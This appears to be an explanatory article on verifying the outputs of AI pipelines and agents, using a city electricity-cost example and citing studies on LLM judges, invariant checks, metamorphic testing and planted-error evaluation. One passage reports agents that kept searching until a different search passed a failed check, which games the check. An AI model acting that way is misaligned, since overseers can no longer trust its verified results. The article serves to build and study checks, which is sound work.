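Most of the evidence that it helps to record an expectation first comes from studies of people, such as nurses who hear a dose before calculating it. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the idea on an AI judge that helped to score short programs. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well despite being wrong. When the judge wrote its own program first and compared the others with it, no wrong programs scored well. On another task the judge's own program was wrong, and the number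 of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports the same pattern for judges that answer exam-style questions first. A model should therefore supply the expected range only for questions it can answer well. Gozel found that having the model solve a few test tasks, which cost pennies, predicted where the method would help.

The question also needs a single right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference answer raised a judge's accuracy on such questions from 65% to 92%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference seemed to make the judge flag correct sentences as wrong.

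### Totals and limiting cases

The 15% error lowers the final cost by only 7%, too little for a rough estimate to reveal, so the checker looks for a total it can compare with a more precise independent figure. The grid operator metered the city's 2025 electricity use at 6.05 billion kWh. The pipeline's figures imply 600,000 × 10,000 kWh, or 6.00 billion, without the error, but only 5.64 billion with it, which is well outside a 3% tolerance.

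Limiting cases take even less work. If growth is zero, the answer should be the 2025 cost of $840 million. The average price per kWh must also be between 12 and 17 cents, whatever the mix of homes and businesses.

Engineers recommend such tests from experience, but there are now measurements for AI agents. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studied agents that ask online databases how many records match certain conditions. If an agent gets the name of a condition slightly wrong, some databases ignore the condition and return a believable number for a broader search. Of 15 public research databases, 11 failed silently in this or a similar way, and one count was 691 times too large.

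The main check is whether the counts for a condition and its opposite add up to the total. Suppose a catalogue has 400 samples, 120 of them human. Searches for human and non-human samples should return 120 and 280, for a total of 400. If the database ignores the condition, both searches return 400 and the sum is 800. Without a check, seven AI models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of the tests with a planted fault. When software compared the totals and withheld any count that failed, this fell to 1.7%, and accuracy on searches without faults stayed the same. The models mostly avoided errors by replying that they couldn't determine the count, so the share of correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%.

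### What else the method would prove

A checker can use the mathematicians' test by applying the pipeline's method to another case whose answer is known. The best case is one in which a suspected flaw would have a large effect. Suppose the pipeline had applied the household electricity price to businesses. Its cost estimate for the city would be $1,125 million, which is 21% too high but inside the expected range, and the usage total would still balance. In a factory town where businesses use 90% of the electricity, the true average price is 12.5 cents, and the same method would overstate the cost by 36%. A checker could easily find that error by comparing the estimate with the town's published electricity revenue.

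The evidence for this test comes almost entirely from human experience with proofs. *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026) describes one attempt to automate it. After an AI model had translated known theorems into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant, a model spent 24 hours trying to derive a contradiction from the translations and found none. That is reassuring, but one search with no result can't show how often the method would catch a bad translation.

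### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks whether outputs change as they should when inputs change, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine it with language models and describes four steps: choose an input, change it in a way that has a predictable effect, run the system on both versions, and compare the outputs. If the tester doubles the city's population and changes nothing else, the cost should double. If the homes' price rises by one cent, the 2027 cost should rise by 2.4 billion × 1.05² × $0.01, or about $26 million.

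All three faulty copies pass the population test, since their wrong answers double too. Metamorphic tests expose faults in how a system combines its inputs, but they don't detect when an agent has looked up the wrong number. They also miss some faults in the formula. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) studied AI-written models of planning problems, such as how to make deliveries at the lowest cost, and proved that a consistent unit error in one quantity passes all their tests that change a single number.

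Swapping two similar items can expose such an error. If the tester exchanges the usage and price of homes with those of businesses, the total cost should stay the same. In the copy with the unit slip, it rises from $450 million to $477 million because the pipeline now divides the homes' usage by 1,000 instead of the businesses'. The swap reveals the slip because it is in the pipeline's formula. If an agent had recorded 6 kWh instead of 6,000, the wrong number would move with the swap and the total wouldn't change.

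Predicting the size of a change reveals more than predicting its direction. Raising growth from 5% to 10% increases the cost in every copy. But the 2027 cost should rise by (1.10/1.05)² − 1, or 9.8%, and in the wrong-year copy it rises by only 4.8%. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) applies the same idea to tax software written by AI agents. A faulty program that taxes everyone at one flat rate still satisfies the rule that people with higher incomes pay more, so the researchers also test how quickly the tax rises with income.

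Li and Hai's tests flagged none of 326 correct planning models and caught 56.1% of planted errors in the main parts of the models. They also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the final answer right, which no comparison with an expected answer could reveal. An earlier method flagged any model whose answer barely moved after an extreme change, and wrongly flagged 54.9% of correct models. A correct model's answer can stay the same, for example when an oven breaks in a bakery that has spares.

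False alarms are harder to avoid with ordinary language. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 rules. One rule was that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the models failed 18% of the tests on average and up to 80% for some rules, but some of these failures were false alarms caused by ambiguous language. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) reduces such false alarms for agents by comparing their actions, such as which meeting they booked, instead of what they wrote.

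### Restating the question from the answer

None of the numerical checks in the table catches the wrong-year copy, because $882 million is the right answer to a different question. To catch it, a model that hasn't seen the request reads the answer with its formula and labelled inputs, then writes down the question that the answer fits. Here the model would write, "What will electricity cost the city's homes and businesses in 2026?" Somebody then compares that question with the request, which is for 2027.

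*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) makes the comparison by checking separately whether the restated claim implies the original and whether the original implies the restated claim. Only the first implication has to hold. A pipeline that gives separate costs for homes and businesses has given more detail than it needed to, but one that gives only the cost for homes hasn't answered the question.

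Mistakes of this kind are common. They spoiled most of the otherwise correct solutions that Feng and colleagues found among their system's answers to Erdős's problems, usually because the system used the wrong meaning of a technical term. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested restating on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. Restating scored 88–93%, depending on the formal language, compared with 80–84% for a single model that was given both texts at once. The score is the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatched pairs rejected. When the restating model was also given the request, the second model missed more mismatches.

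The advantage was much smaller with better models. The strongest model did about as well when it saw both texts at once, along with a list of harmless rewordings. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which restating did worse than direct comparison. The evidence from people who check translations by translating them back is also mixed. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites one study in which this helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction, and another in which it made 52 users more confident without improving their translations. A translator can also hide a mistake by guessing what the author meant and correcting it when translating back.

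Restating can't reveal a mistake in the request itself. Feng and colleagues' system correctly solved one problem as Erdős had published it, but experts found that his wording didn't match the problem he had intended.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The right tolerance depends on what misses and false alarms cost. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that a closer check costs $200 and always shows whether an answer is right. A 10% tolerance on the usage total flags 50 wrong answers and 9 correct ones, while a 3% tolerance flags 80 wrong answers and 90 correct ones. The tighter tolerance catches 30 more wrong answers but requires 111 additional closer checks, which cost $22,200. It is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than $740 of damage, as it easily could in a city's budget.

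More than half of the alarms at the tighter limit are false, so rejecting every flagged answer would discard 90 correct ones. Dip and colleagues' software withholds a result only if the failed check has an estimated false alarm rate of at most 1%, and otherwise attaches a warning. For a rule learned from *n* correct examples, they estimate the rate as 1/(*n* + 2), so the rule has to hold in at least 98 examples before the software withholds a result that breaks it.

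A warning alone does little to prevent wrong answers. When the software warned agents that a count had failed the balance check, they still answered wrongly in 70.1% of the tests. Their stated confidence fell and many mentioned the warning, so they had noticed it. Telling agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong answers to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% between models. People also carry on after warnings, as the designers of the Hartford roof did. The software should therefore hold back a flagged answer until somebody has finished the closer check.

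The closer check should use a different method from the original work. Dip and colleagues found that repeating every search helped with temporary faults but left 74.4% of answers wrong when the fault persisted. In the electricity example, the checker could compare home usage and business usage separately against the meters, and would find that only home usage is too low.

The pipeline shouldn't repair its own answer and then release it without a new check. In another test by Dip and colleagues, software that recalculated failed counts using a different method produced 49 wrong counts marked as verified. Agents that could still see a rejected count sometimes kept searching until a different search passed the check.

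### Measuring the check with planted errors

A tester can measure how well a final check works by planting errors of known kind and size in copies of confirmed answers, mixing in some correct copies, and calculating the catch rate for each kind and size. In the electricity example, checking the usage total catches a 15% understatement of homes' usage but misses a 5% one, which makes the total only 2.8% too low. To test AI agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) also plants faults in the agents' instructions and tools.

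Some of the correct copies should contain harmless changes, such as writing every quantity in megawatt-hours. Otherwise a checker can do well just by detecting edits. About a third of Amster and colleagues' pairs had harmless changes for this reason.

Planted errors can also reveal a gap in the check. Gozel ran a set of tests on 16 deliberately broken programs, and the tests caught 15. They missed a program that sorted a list it should have left unchanged, because the only test for this used a list that was already in order.

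A check may do worse on real errors than on planted ones. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a model caught 85% of false citations made by altering real ones, but only 66% of those that language models had invented. Dip and colleagues designed their check for particular faults. When they tested it on six new kinds of fault, running the software without an agent, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

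Errors that look realistic can still be the wrong ones to plant. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 83.7% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work. But the AI's mistakes were mostly confined to a single condition or boundary, while 28.3% of the students' programs fitted none of the main error categories. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter test. The researchers took 100 multiplications that a model had got wrong, stopped each just before its first mistake, and generated 10,000 artificial errors at that point. Nearly all the model's actual mistakes appeared among them.

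The mix of planted errors also has to match the mix of errors the pipeline actually makes. Suppose a check catches 95% of unit slips, 40% of wrong inputs and 70% of answers to the wrong question. If the tester plants equal numbers of each, the check catches 68% overall. If 60% of the pipeline's real errors are wrong inputs, 30% are answers to the wrong question and 10% are unit slips, the check catches only about 55% of them. The best guide to the real mix is a log of the errors people have found in the pipeline's earlier answers.

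### Errors that need checks inside the pipeline

Suppose the 15% error is in the price for homes instead of their usage. The answer is again $859 million, but now the usage total balances, so all three checks in the table pass. The utility's published revenue for 2025 would reveal this error, unless an agent had also found a price of 13.7 cents for businesses instead of 12. The two errors would then cancel exactly, and no comparison of total costs would reveal them.

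A comparison can also miss a fault that affects both sides. If a database counts every entry that begins with "human", including "humanoid", it makes the same mistake when searching for non-human samples, so the two counts still add up. AI judges also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another judge's errors on health questions 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Taking the middle verdict of the three was never more accurate than using the best single model.

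To catch such errors, the pipeline has to check its inputs and intermediate results before combining them. It can store a unit with every number, test each database search as Dip and colleagues did, and compare every input that makes up a large part of the answer with a second source. It should also link each figure to its source so that a person can check it. For example, a person can compare the homes' price with the utility's published tariff in seconds.
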